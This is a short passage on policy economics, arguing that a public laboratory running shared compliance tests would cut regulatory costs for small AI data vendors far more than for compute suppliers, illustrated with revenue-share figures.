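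Shared testing can reduce this disadvantage. Suppose a new rule requires a test that costs each supplier $400,000 to develop and run alone. That is 20% of revenue for a data vendor that earns $2 million, but only 0.1% for one that earns $400 million. If a public laboratory develops the test once for $5 million and charges $20,000 to run it, the small vendor pays 1% of its revenue. If every developer accepts the result, the vendor may find it easier to enter the market than before the rule.

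Somebody still has to provide the $5 million, and the laboratory needs enough staff to avoid long queues. It also has to change the test regularly so that suppliers can't prepare for the exact questions. Shared testing should help data vendors much more than compute suppliers, whose main barrier to entry is the cost of chips, buildings and power.
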